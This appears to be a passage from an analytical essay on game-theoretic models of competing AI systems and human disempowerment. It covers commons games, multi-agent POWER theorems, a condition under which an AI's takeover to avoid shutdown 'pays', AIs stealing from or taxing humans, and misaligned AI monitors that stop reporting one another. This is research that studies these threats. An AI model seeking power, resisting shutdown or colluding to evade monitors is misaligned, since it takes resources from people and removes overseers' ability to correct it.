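Legal protection also counts as defence. A court that enforces an owner's title can make a site harder to take, though the title doesn't protect the owner from rising prices for everything they have to buy. Companies may also be able to avoid liability. AI Impacts describes how a company under competitive pressure might use AI to find pesticides that work better but cause harm that is harder to trace back to the company. People whose injuries nobody can trace are undefended in the same sense as a site whose title no court enforces.

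Why wouldn't the human put up at least some fight? Corchón shows that contenders with high costs may do best by spending nothing at all, and his condition has a striking consequence when there are many rivals. Suppose *n* contenders each pay 1 for a unit of effort, and a human who values the prize as they do pays *d*. It is worth the human's while to compete only if

d < n/(n − 1).

Against one contender, some effort always pays. Against two, it pays only if the human's effort costs less than twice as much as theirs, and against ten, only if it costs less than about 1.11 times as much. So a human who is 20% less efficient than the AIs would resist one of them and give up against ten. Being a bystander can be a result of the rivalry, and not just a position that some people happened to start in. (Someone to whom the prize is worth more can bear proportionally higher costs, which may keep people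 fighting for their drinking water after they have stopped fighting for a field.)

Humans could pool their efforts. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups fight less than small ones because each member leaves the work to the others. Corchón finds that this depends on the prize. If everyone in the group can enjoy it in full, as with a law, the larger group generally makes the greater total effort. If the members have to divide it, each has less to fight for, and the smaller group can make the greater effort as long as costs don't rise too steeply. Land, water and energy have to be divided, so a large human population defending them against a few contenders may make less total effort than the contenders do.

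### If the resource grows back

The game treats the resource as a fixed stock, but forests, fish and some groundwater renew themselves. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a renewable resource used by one responsible population and any number of greedy ones. The responsible population has a policy, such as a subsidy for low consumption, that would sustain the resource if no one else were using it. The leader of each greedy population chooses an extraction rate, and the leader's payoff is that rate multiplied by the level at which the resource eventually settles.

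More greedy populations don't always mean collapse. The outcome depends on how strongly the responsible population's policy rewards restraint. Let *r* be what a member gains by consuming little when the resource is nearly gone and everyone else in the population is also consuming little. Let *t* be what the same member would gain by consuming heavily when the resource is plentiful. If *r* is positive, then as the number of greedy populations grows, the resource settles at

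r/(r + t)

of its full level. Vahmian and Paarporn set *t* at 2.1 in their numerical examples. With *r* at 0.8 the resource settles at about 28%, and with *r* at 0.2 at about 9%. If *r* is zero or negative, the resource dwindles to nothing. Each greedy population's payoff shrinks towards zero in every case, so the greedy populations don't prosper either.

A resource that can be restored sometimes survives a growing number of contenders, whereas in the fixed-stock game the remainder always shrinks towards zero. When it does survive, the outcome isn't obviously better for the responsible population. The greedy populations' total extraction rises to match the rate at which the responsible population can restore the resource, and nearly everyone in the responsible population ends up consuming little. If humans were the responsible population and the resource were a forest, their restraint would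 keep the forest alive while the contenders harvested the regrowth.

A worse outcome is possible even when *r* is positive. If the greedy populations are already extracting so much that the resource would collapse even if any one of them stopped, none can save it by stopping alone, and none has a reason to stop. Vahmian and Paarporn find infinitely many outcomes of this kind. They set these aside to study outcomes in which the resource survives, so their more hopeful results assume that the contenders have avoided this collapse.

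### If the users make rules

The herdsmen in Hardin's account never talk to one another. The historical record is less bleak than his account, and several critics think he misdescribed the problem. Karpoff (2021) calls the argument conceptually flawed because it blames free choice in a world of limits and leads to coercive remedies. Karpoff prefers the earlier literature on property rights, including Gordon's work. On that view, the outcome depends on whether anyone has the right to keep others out.

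Gilles and colleagues credit the political scientist Elinor Ostrom with pointing out that many communities have governed their commons successfully. Ostrom and colleagues compared existing case studies of irrigation systems and found that 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well. No single set of rules explained the successes, but long-lasting systems tended to share several features: clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders, and rules that most of the people affected could help change.

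Ostrom's group also studied the problem in the laboratory. Eight people divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Game theory predicted that they would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared resource, although they would have earned much more with 36. At first, people who could not communicate did even worse than predicted. When they could talk face to face, they agreed on lower amounts and often kept their promises, even though nothing enforced them. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned the most, about 90% of the maximum.

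These results suggest that the commons game describes strangers who can't communicate, but predicts too much overuse among people who can. AI agents may not behave like the people in these experiments. But Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion include narrow channels of communication and one-off decisions that other agents can't easily observe, which are close to the conditions in which Ostrom found that people overuse a shared resource. Stopping AI agents from conspiring against humans may therefore also stop them from agreeing to leave enough water in the reservoir.

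Governing a commons well doesn't necessarily protect people outside it, either. The farmers who ran their own irrigation systems were looking after water they needed themselves. Ten contenders who followed their example would look after the reservoir for themselves, and a clear rule about who may use it could shut humans out completely. Ostrom observed that the people affected usually have a say in the rules, but this would help humans only if the contenders, or someone with power over them, counted a household that drinks from the reservoir as affected.

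## What do theorems about power-seeking say once there are many agents?

The commons game assumes that every contender wants the same resource. Some researchers have tried to derive this assumption by proving theorems that average over the goals an agent might have. In the best-known work, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results in 2021 about a single agent that always makes the best choice for its goal.

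Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door lets the agent pick either of two others. Nobody knows what the agent likes, but it can rank the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them its favourite is behind the right door. An agent with an unknown goal is therefore more likely to go right than left.

Turner and colleagues extended this to agents that move through a network of states and earn a reward in each. Thorstad explains that if the options open from state A include a relabelled copy of those open from state B, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards between states favour A as favour B. An agent that has been switched off has only one option, so most goals favour staying on.

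POWER, the quantity that A has more of, is the best result an agent can expect, averaged over the goals it might have. The capitals distinguish it from the everyday word. If the three outcomes behind the doors are worth 1, 2 and 3 in random order, the left door gives a POWER of 2 and the right door about 2.67.

These proofs model a single agent. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad points out that they gave no extended argument for this.

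### POWER among several agents

Once there are other agents, what one agent can achieve depends on what the rest do. Turner's first idea was to measure what an agent could achieve even if everyone else did their utmost to stop it. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, settled on something less pessimistic. They hold the other agents' strategies fixed and ask how well this agent could do against them:

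POWERᵢ = E[maxₐ fᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here *t* is agent *i*'s goal, *a* is an action it could take, and σ₋ᵢ is the other agents' strategies. The function *f* gives the agent's expected payoff given these, and E averages over its possible goals. The agent's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula because POWER measures what an agent could do rather than what it does.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, and the spoiler gets 1 if they differ, so the payoffs always sum to 1. Each player has only one goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

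If the spoiler always shows heads, the matcher could win every time, so the matcher's POWER is 1, even if it actually keeps showing tails. If the spoiler chooses heads or tails with equal probability, the matcher wins half the time whatever it does, so its POWER is 1/2.

| Matcher plays | Spoiler plays | Matcher's POWER | Spoiler's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
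| Even mix | Always heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Even mix | Heads ¾ of the time | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Even mix | Even mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Stavrianos and Turner prove that this pattern is general. In a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same number *c*, the players' POWER sums to at least *c*. The sum equals *c* exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning none of them could do better by changing only their own strategy.

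The proof is that the most a player could get is at least what the player does get. Summing over all players, total POWER is at least the total payoff, *c*. The two totals can be equal only if every player is already doing as well as possible against the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Any excess over *c* comes from mistakes, which the sum counts twice. In the top row of the table, the matcher wins the 1, but the spoiler could have won it by switching to tails, so it counts toward both players' POWER. When the spoiler learns to mix, the spoiler's own POWER stays at 0.5, but the matcher loses the chance to exploit a bad player.

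Stavrianos and Turner conclude that POWER gets scarcer as agents get smarter, and they suggest a broader principle of power-scarcity, in which one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. In the comments, Adam Shimi objects that this is obvious, since playing well in such a game leaves the others less room to do well. Turner replies that the theorem was a surprise, because it had seemed that total POWER must be constant. Daniel Kokotajlo finds it odd that total POWER is highest when everybody plays badly. His observation is a good reason not to treat a fall in total POWER as a loss to the group, as is the fact that the players' payoffs add up to exactly 1 in every row of the table.

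The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An agent that could bind itself this way would have power over its rivals that the formula doesn't measure.

### Which player loses

The theorem fixes the total at equilibrium but not how the players divide it. Suppose three AIs and humanity share something worth 1. Each AI could get 0.2 and humans 0.4, or each AI could get 0.33 and humans 0.01. Both divisions are consistent with the theorem, and the AIs have equal shares in both.

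It does become more informative if humans are bystanders. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a shared pool of resources can be treated as an agent with no actions, whose reward depends on how much the others consume. A person who can only watch can be treated the same way. They have no choices to make badly, so their POWER is just the reward they receive.

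In the valley of 1,000 hectares, suppose that each of ten contenders could acquire up to 70 hectares, all from the human farmers, and that everyone's payoff is their share of the land. While the contenders are inexperienced and take only 10 hectares each, humans have a POWER of 0.9 and each contender has 0.07, for a total of 1.6. Once every contender has learned to take 70 hectares, each still has a POWER of 0.07, but the humans' POWER has fallen to 0.3, which accounts for the entire drop in the total from 1.6 to 1.

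### When the total isn't constant

I chose that example to fit the theorem; most real situations don't.

In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains the others lose, for every combination of goals and actions. That rules out gains from trade, or from a better battery that leaves everyone with more electricity. A fixed stock of land isn't enough to make a game constant-sum. *Zero Sum Is a Misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory are utilities, and that moving resources around without changing their total can still change total utility.

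Under Mohseni's formula for well-being, with productivity set to 1, humans who drop from 300 hectares to 200 lose about 0.08 of well-being. If a single AI held the other 700 hectares and the same formula applied to it, it would gain less than 0.05 from the extra 100. The transfer lowers total utility even though total land is unchanged, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem applies especially poorly to agents that seek only a little power. In the constant-sum valley, an agent that stops at 10 hectares when it could have had 70 is making a mistake by its own standards. If it stops because it has no use for more land, its payoff no longer rises with its land, and the game is no longer constant-sum.

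Stavrianos told a reader that power-scarcity in other games was a conjecture. At the opposite extreme, where all players have identical payoffs, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that there is no scarcity and everyone can have as much POWER as in their best case. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, tried to connect the two extremes by measuring how well the players' interests agree in any given game. It considers the sum of the payoffs and their covariance, then proposes a new measure, but it doesn't prove a link between that measure and the scarcity of POWER. Humans and AIs with some shared and some conflicting interests fall between the two extremes, where power-scarcity is unproved.

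### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied the cases in between by experiment, using a simulated human and a simulated AI on a grid. They first trained the human to pursue each of many random goals while the AI moved at random. Then they froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI to pursue its own random goals. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI will learn so much faster than people that human behaviour is effectively fixed. It also changes the meaning of the human's POWER, which here measures how well the human's old habits work once the AI has been trained, not the best the human could do by adapting.

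Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions. Their smallest grid, three cells by three, has 81 combinations. When the two agents had identical goals, their POWER was perfectly correlated. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, so positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human. The correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

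The next experiments used a maze of 31 cells, which gives 961 combinations of positions for two agents, and kept the agents' goals unrelated. In some runs the agents could pass through each other. In others they could not share a cell, which left 930 combinations and let one agent block the other.

| Correlation between the human's and the AI's POWER | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
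| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents a little less opposed, because both lost options when they stood next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when the human was inside and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Harris and Suo saw this only in agents that valued the next step at more than about 90% of the present one, and it appeared quite suddenly.

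The agents can walk through each other but are still opposed, because Harris and Suo give each one a random reward for every combination of both positions. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. A human who cared only about their own position would lose nothing to an AI that couldn't block their way, so some of the negative correlation comes from giving each agent preferences about where the other one stands. Harris calls the series direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. That seems a bit strong, and Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

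More importantly, the experiments never included a second AI, so they don't test whether rivals would hold an AI in check. Adding one to the maze would raise the number of combinations to 29,791 and wouldn't necessarily help the human. A rival that drove the first AI away from the corridor to take the same cell would leave the human just as stuck.

### How much unknown goals can predict

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops most of the assumptions about rewards. It defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If an option widens that range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power widens the range in roughly this way.

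Most real choices involve a trade-off, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict how an agent with an unknown goal will choose. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and raising any one to a probability of 1/4, which leaves the rest at 1/12 each. Ruling one out is better for an agent that dreads a single outcome and likes all the others equally (an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12), while raising one is better for an agent that wants a single outcome and doesn't care about the rest (1/4 instead of 1/9).

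Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks power-seeking is most predictable in agents with a good chance of gaining it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous, we may learn "relatively little" from instrumental convergence about what agents will do.

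This weakens the argument that competition squeezes humans, but more in some cases than in others. A working balance of power keeps any agent from gaining absolute power, and a grab for power is easiest to predict when absolute power is within reach. Taking from humans also becomes harder to predict when it is difficult or risky. But agents give up little by taking resources that are easy to get, and undefended human holdings are about as easy to get as any.

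Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by speaking up, each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and stop deferring, but doesn't prove when or how far.

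Thorstad doubts that counting goals can predict behaviour at all. Suppose engineers replace an AI's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so the counting argument implies that most agents should go there. If they would, engineers could easily remove the danger by building Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would stay out because it sees that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do.

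Thorstad also objects that goals aren't assigned at random. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than others. Turner has since added a warning to the post on multi-agent POWER that reward functions should not be treated as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards shape an agent's behaviour in training without necessarily becoming what it wants.

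Thorstad mainly disputes the step from seeking some power to seeking enough to disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Competition could squeeze humans even if each agent sought only some power, but a great many agents would have to do so at once. A count of possible goals is weak evidence that they all would.

### One aggressive agent among several

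Denis Saklakov, in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns 1 per step, and humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step unless it takes over, at a one-time cost *C*. If γ is the weight it gives to the next step relative to the present one, a takeover pays when

γ/(1 − γ) − C > 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

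With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 to the AI and takeover is worth 99 minus the loss it causes the AI, so the AI takes over if that loss is below about 49. Saklakov argues that stable peace is impossible if an AI would lose nothing by a takeover, because humans who understand this will try to shut it down first.

Saklakov then conjectures that one AI like this is enough to destabilise a whole group of AIs, since its first move could force the others to react. If so, the safety of a balance of power would depend on its most aggressive member. Saklakov offers no theorem for the case of several AIs.

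The formula suggests that rivals could push either way. If the threat of their retaliation added 60 to the cost, the AI in the example would stay peaceful. If their presence instead raised its chance of destruction from 1% to 5% a step, cooperation would be worth only about 17, and takeover would pay at any cost below about 82. (This assumes that a successful takeover also removes the danger from rivals, which with many rivals it might not.)

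Like Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence, this model does not cover an AI that stays peaceful and buys a little more land than it needs.

### Many weak agents

Researchers have partly allowed for the fact that real agents don't always make the best choice for their goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the single-agent results to a class of agents that choose less than optimally, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended them to agents that learn their own goals. Both extensions concern one agent at a time. There seems to be no published theorem about many weak optimisers that draw on the same resource.

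Such a theorem would have to show how POWER changes when payoffs don't sum to a constant, how much of any loss falls on a party that cannot act in the game, and whether adding competitors increases or reduces that loss. The commons game shows the effect of adding competitors, but only for agents with one particular payoff.

It would also need a measure of what humans can still do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes one that counts the goals a person could reach, given how the AI and other people will probably behave. Someone who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has a power of log₂ *k*. If a household could once reach any of 16 goals and can now reach any of only 4, its power has fallen from 4 to 2. The number of contenders that caused the fall doesn't affect the measure, so it could detect a squeeze in which no single contender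 took much.

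## When would rival AIs compete to treat humans well?

The commons game models what humans have as a stock that contenders use up, but people also produce new things every year. An AI that takes everything now may find little to take later. If AIs want what humans make, they might compete for productive humans by taking less from them, as towns compete for taxpayers by lowering taxes.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) works out this idea for an AI that is far stronger than humans and places no value on their welfare. The AI wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

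Thompson starts with humans who can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or capping its electricity. If the AI believes the threat, it will buy what it wants instead of stealing it. But the threat is believable only if punishing a theft would harm humans less than tolerating it, which is less likely when many agents each steal a little. Suppose, for illustration, that each theft does humans 5 units of harm and punishing it separately would do them 8. Humans will tolerate each theft, and if ten agents each steal that much, humans will lose 50 units. A court that could deal with all ten for a total of 8 units would be worth having. Thompson accepts that people may sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, as they tolerate some crime.

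### Somewhere else to go

Thompson then assumes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. Humans who lose their zinc to the local AI can move part of their production to a rival's territory. This option, called exit, gives the local AI a reason to skim, or take little enough that people stay.

Let *S* be what the AI gains in a year by stealing everything, *T* what it gains by skimming, and *s* what it can still get each year once people have moved. Thompson assumes that *S* is the largest and *s* the smallest. Let *d* be the AI's patience, the weight it gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. An AI that skims every year collects a total worth *T*/(1 − *d*). One that steals collects *S* once and *s* every year afterwards, which is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Skimming is at least as good when

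d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra gain from stealing today. The left side is the output lost by driving people away, discounted because the loss comes later.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 4, the AI skims if its patience is at least 4/6, or about 0.67. At a patience of 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 46. At 0.5, skimming is worth 12 and stealing 14, so the AI steals.

The threat of leaving is stronger when people can take more with them. If their departure would cut the AI's later gains to 1, the AI will skim if its patience is at least 0.44. If they can move so little that the AI would still get 5.5, its patience must be at least 0.89 for it to skim.

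Rivals might also bid down how much each one skims, which Thompson's formula takes as given. In the example, an AI with a patience of 0.9 would rather accept 4.6 a year than steal. But however patient it is, it won't accept less than 4, because it could get that much after people had left. Being able to leave therefore moderates how much the AI takes, but humans still do much worse than they would under trade, because the AI never goes back to buying zinc. Thompson assumes that it gains more by stealing, even if only from the people who remain, than by trading.

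### One bandit or many

Thompson next considers one AI with no rivals, which nobody can escape. It still has a reason for restraint, because it can tax everything people make and so loses revenue when they make less. If it takes all their zinc, they won't bother to produce much more. The AI taxes instead of stealing under the same condition as before, *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, except that *s* is now low because people have stopped working rather than because they have moved.

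Thompson thinks such an AI would probably be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more, which would not require kindness. Thompson says the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves people, so it would give them food, education and medical care to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them.

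In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because there are many AIs and each has only a weak claim to what humans hold. Humans then have to move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is almost nothing to steal, and an AI that wants zinc has to pay for it in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough, which means a discount factor of at least 0.6 if trade is worth 5 to it and ignoring humans is worth 3. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on people in precolonial west central Africa who dealt with bandits by trading on credit.

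Thompson ranks the four cases from best to worst for humans in the order below.

| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish the AI | buys | buys |
| Humans can move to a rival | skims | steals everything once, then gets less |
| One dominant AI | taxes | steals everything it can each year |
| Many AIs with insecure claims | pays in advance | ignores people living at subsistence |

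The results for a patient AI don't fit the ranking very well. If each letter stands for the same amount throughout, a patient AI takes as much from people who can leave as from people who can't. Being able to leave matters mainly when the AI is impatient, because people who can flee lose everything only once. In the case ranked worst, a patient AI pays for what it wants, which is the best outcome humans can have in that game.

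I think the ranking is probably right anyway, for a reason the model omits. The final game includes only one AI and leaves out the rivals that made its claim insecure. If the AI paid for zinc in advance, a rival might seize the zinc as soon as humans had made it. The AI would then have little reason to pay, and humans would stay at subsistence.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in 1993, arguing that villagers are better off with one stationary bandit than with a succession of roving ones. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who has settled in the village and keeps other bandits out, takes a regular share and leaves enough for people to plant again. He may even protect them, since their harvest is his income.

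So many AIs without secure claims can be worse for humans than a single dominant one. Thompson's formula shows how this might happen. Suppose an AI has a patience of 0.95, and each of its rivals has an independent 5% chance every year of driving it out, after which it gets nothing. With six rivals, it has about a 74% chance of keeping its claim for another year, so next year's gains count for about 0.70 of this year's. That is just above the 0.67 needed for skimming. A seventh rival lowers the figure to about 0.66, so the AI steals instead.

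Rival AIs give people somewhere else to go if one AI treats them badly, but they also make each AI less sure that it will still be around to benefit from restraint toward them. A few rivals with secure territories would therefore be much better for humans than many rivals without them.

Some safety researchers have suggested giving AIs short-term goals so that they have less reason to gather power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an AI that doesn't care about next year has no reason to leave anything for later. The warning applies only if the AI is already strong enough to get away with stealing, which is what the researchers hope to prevent.

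### How much can bidding win?

In Mohseni's model, an AI makes a deal with humans instead of choosing how much to steal from them. Two or more AIs bid for humans as a partner, and humans can work with only one. If the winner leaves humans a share *x* of all resources, its output is proportional to 1 − *x*. The loser has to produce without humans, so its output is proportional to its independence, θ. Each AI keeps raising its offer as long as winning is better than losing, so the bidding stops at

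x = 1 − θ.

At that point humans receive the whole value of their cooperation, and the winner is no better off than the loser. The formula doesn't include the number of bidders or their capability, so two hundred AIs with an independence of 0.95 will offer the same 5% as two would.

Whether 5% is enough depends on how much more productive AI has made the resources humans hold. If those resources are ten times as productive as before, humans need a tenth as many to stay at the pre-AI baseline of about 0.63.

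| AI's independence | Most that bidding can win for humans | Human well-being at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.39 |
| 1 | nothing | 0 |

Bidding easily protects humans at an independence of 0.5 and fails at 0.95.

Competition helps humans a great deal in the upper part of this table. A single AI with all the bargaining power would give humans only what they needed to keep working or what they could get if talks broke down, whichever was better. Suppose they need 5% of resources to keep working and would be worse off than that if talks broke down. Their well-being would then be 0.39, below the baseline, even though the AI depended on them for half its output. If a second AI bid against the first, their share could rise from 5% to 50%. This is the best case for competition in either author's work.

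The result holds only if the bidders compete with one another, and Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party. It also holds only if humans don't undercut one another, since AIs that can buy the same thing from several groups will pay each group very little.

Humans' second source of leverage in this model is their ability to destroy some of the AI's output, which corresponds to the punishments in Thompson's model. If they can destroy a fraction γ of what the AI could produce with all resources, they can stay above the baseline only if the share they need is below 1 − θ + γ. At an independence (θ) of 0.95, humans who need a tenth must be able to destroy more than 5% of that output. Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AIs grow more capable, unless the damage humans can do grows just as fast.

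### What the two authors disagree about

Thompson and Mohseni draw opposite lessons, but their mathematics is compatible. Thompson assumes that AIs want human output. If they don't, *S*, *T* and *s* all fall to zero, and there is nothing to skim. Mohseni treats this demand as a quantity that can run out. For example, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition among farmers for horses couldn't prevent this, because the farmers no longer needed horses.

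Thompson replies that comparative advantage will keep AIs wanting human output, since even an AI that is better than humans at mining zinc may have more valuable things to do. Mohseni agrees that this keeps independence below 1, but comparative advantage protects humans only if what they add is worth more than the share of resources they need.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people by accident, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans might pay it to stop. But it's hard to see what they would pay with. An AI that doesn't want what humans produce might still want their land or energy, but if nobody can punish it, it can take those without making a deal.

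Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, restricts a bargaining model to AIs of roughly human-level power for a related reason. Strategic models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the ants can't deter them. Thompson could answer that people treat bees more carefully than ants because bees make honey. That seems right, but it also shows how much the argument depends on humans producing something AIs value.

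A gradual decline in the value of human output can lead an AI to steal from humans before that value reaches zero. Suppose the amounts in Thompson's skimming example shrink by 30% a year because the AI needs less and less from humans. An AI with a patience of 0.95 then values next year's gains at 0.665 of this year's, just below the threshold, so it steals now.

A deal struck today has a similar weakness because, as both Mohseni and Goldstein point out, a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep to its terms once it is stronger. Humans who expect the AI to break the deal may prefer to halt AI development, even when both sides could gain from continuing if the AI could bind itself to the terms. Mohseni therefore recommends that, while humans can still refuse to continue, they set up ways to commit AIs to future terms.

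Thompson's argument also requires that humans have a real option to leave. They will flee to a rival AI only if it will take less from them than the local one does. Thompson suggests it might take less because it wants zinc less, is more benevolent, or is better at stealing. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different AIs will want the same resources, makes the first reason less likely. Benevolence would help, but then the protection would come from the rival's values, and competition would only give humans access to them.

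Exit also requires each AI to have its own territory, which software agents lack when they buy electricity from the same grid or draw water from the same river. A programmer can move her work, and perhaps her savings, from one AI's platform to another's, but a farmer who moves has to leave his field behind. Someone who needs clean water and sells nothing has no output to withdraw, so no AI loses anything when that person leaves.

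Finally, Thompson and Mohseni ask different questions. Thompson asks when AIs would stop short of taking everything, while Mohseni asks when humans would be at least as well off as before AI. An AI that took more than half of everything people made every year could meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

### Do AIs that care about humans survive competition?

An AI might also leave humans a share because it cares about them. In the commons game described earlier, a little concern for humans limited how much they lost, provided that every contender had it. Mohseni asks whether that concern would last if some AIs spread faster than others.

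Consider two variants, or versions, of an AI. The aligned variant leaves humans a share *a* of the resources it controls, and the misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *p* of its resources. If each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, a few misaligned AIs can invade an aligned population when

pq < a.

In other words, they spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of being generous.

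Now suppose that the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and misaligned ones don't report anybody. Detection then gets worse as misalignment spreads. If *q*₀ is the rate of detection when every AI is aligned and *z* is the misaligned fraction, detection falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*). When *pq*₀ is larger than *a*, there is a tipping point at

z = 1 − a/(pq₀).

Below this fraction, misaligned variants die out. Above it, they take over.

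Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 0.1 of their resources, the penalty for misaligned AIs is 0.5, and the initial probability of detection is 0.4. An aligned AI keeps 0.9 of its resources. The first misaligned AI faces an expected penalty of 0.2 and keeps only 0.8, so aligned AIs outcompete it. When half the population is misaligned, the probability of detection has fallen to 0.2 and the expected penalty to 0.1, so both variants keep 0.9. This is the tipping point. If some accident pushes the misaligned fraction above a half, misaligned AIs keep more than aligned ones, and their advantage grows as they multiply.

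The more aligned AIs leave for humans, the easier their population is to invade. If they left 0.2 instead of 0.1, the tipping point would fall to zero, and even a handful of misaligned AIs would no longer die out. Monitors from outside the population would keep detecting 40% of misaligned AIs however many there were, so the tipping point would disappear, and in the example with 0.1 the misaligned AIs would always lose ground. Mohseni recommends outside monitors for this reason, but a balance of power in which AIs police one another has none.

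Mohseni also shows that care for humans is a public good among AIs, meaning that when one AI gives humans resources, every AI that cares about them benefits. Each would therefore rather another AI did the giving. In equilibrium, an AI gives something to humans only if every AI that cares more about them has already given everything it has.

Over time, this puts the most caring AIs at a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs start with equal shares of all output. One gives half its share to humans. The other gives nothing, and because it keeps more, it grows 9% a year faster. Humans' share of output falls from 25% at the start to about 15% after ten years and less than 10% after seventeen. The generous AI could make up the difference by giving more, but it would then fall behind faster.

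Mohseni proves a general version of this. If any AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually drops to the baseline level or below, however much the other AIs care. The exception is a population in which every AI cares equally, since all of them can then give the same fraction and none falls behind. This weakens the hope that a friendly minority of AIs would look after humans. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a tenth of AIs share human values, but if those AIs use their own resources for human welfare, they will shrink to less than a tenth.

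Mohseni simulates a path on which capability rises a thousandfold while AIs become fully independent of humans. At the start, four-fifths of the AI population gives human well-being a weight of at least 0.99 out of 1, and 1% gives it no weight. With a fixed mix of variants, average human well-being drops below the baseline 75% of the way along the path. Slow selection moves that point to 68%, and fast selection moves it to 29%. Mohseni chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't a forecast.

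### Natural selection or dog breeding?

All of this assumes that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known argument that they will. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs satisfy all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that do well.

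Hendrycks expects this process to reward selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI at the expense of others, whatever its motives. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI may rarely break the law, but it does better on average because it can do so when that is useful. Other companies then copy that approach. Even if some developers build AIs that put humans first, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. AI generations can also be very short, so the change might take years rather than the millennia that biological evolution would take.

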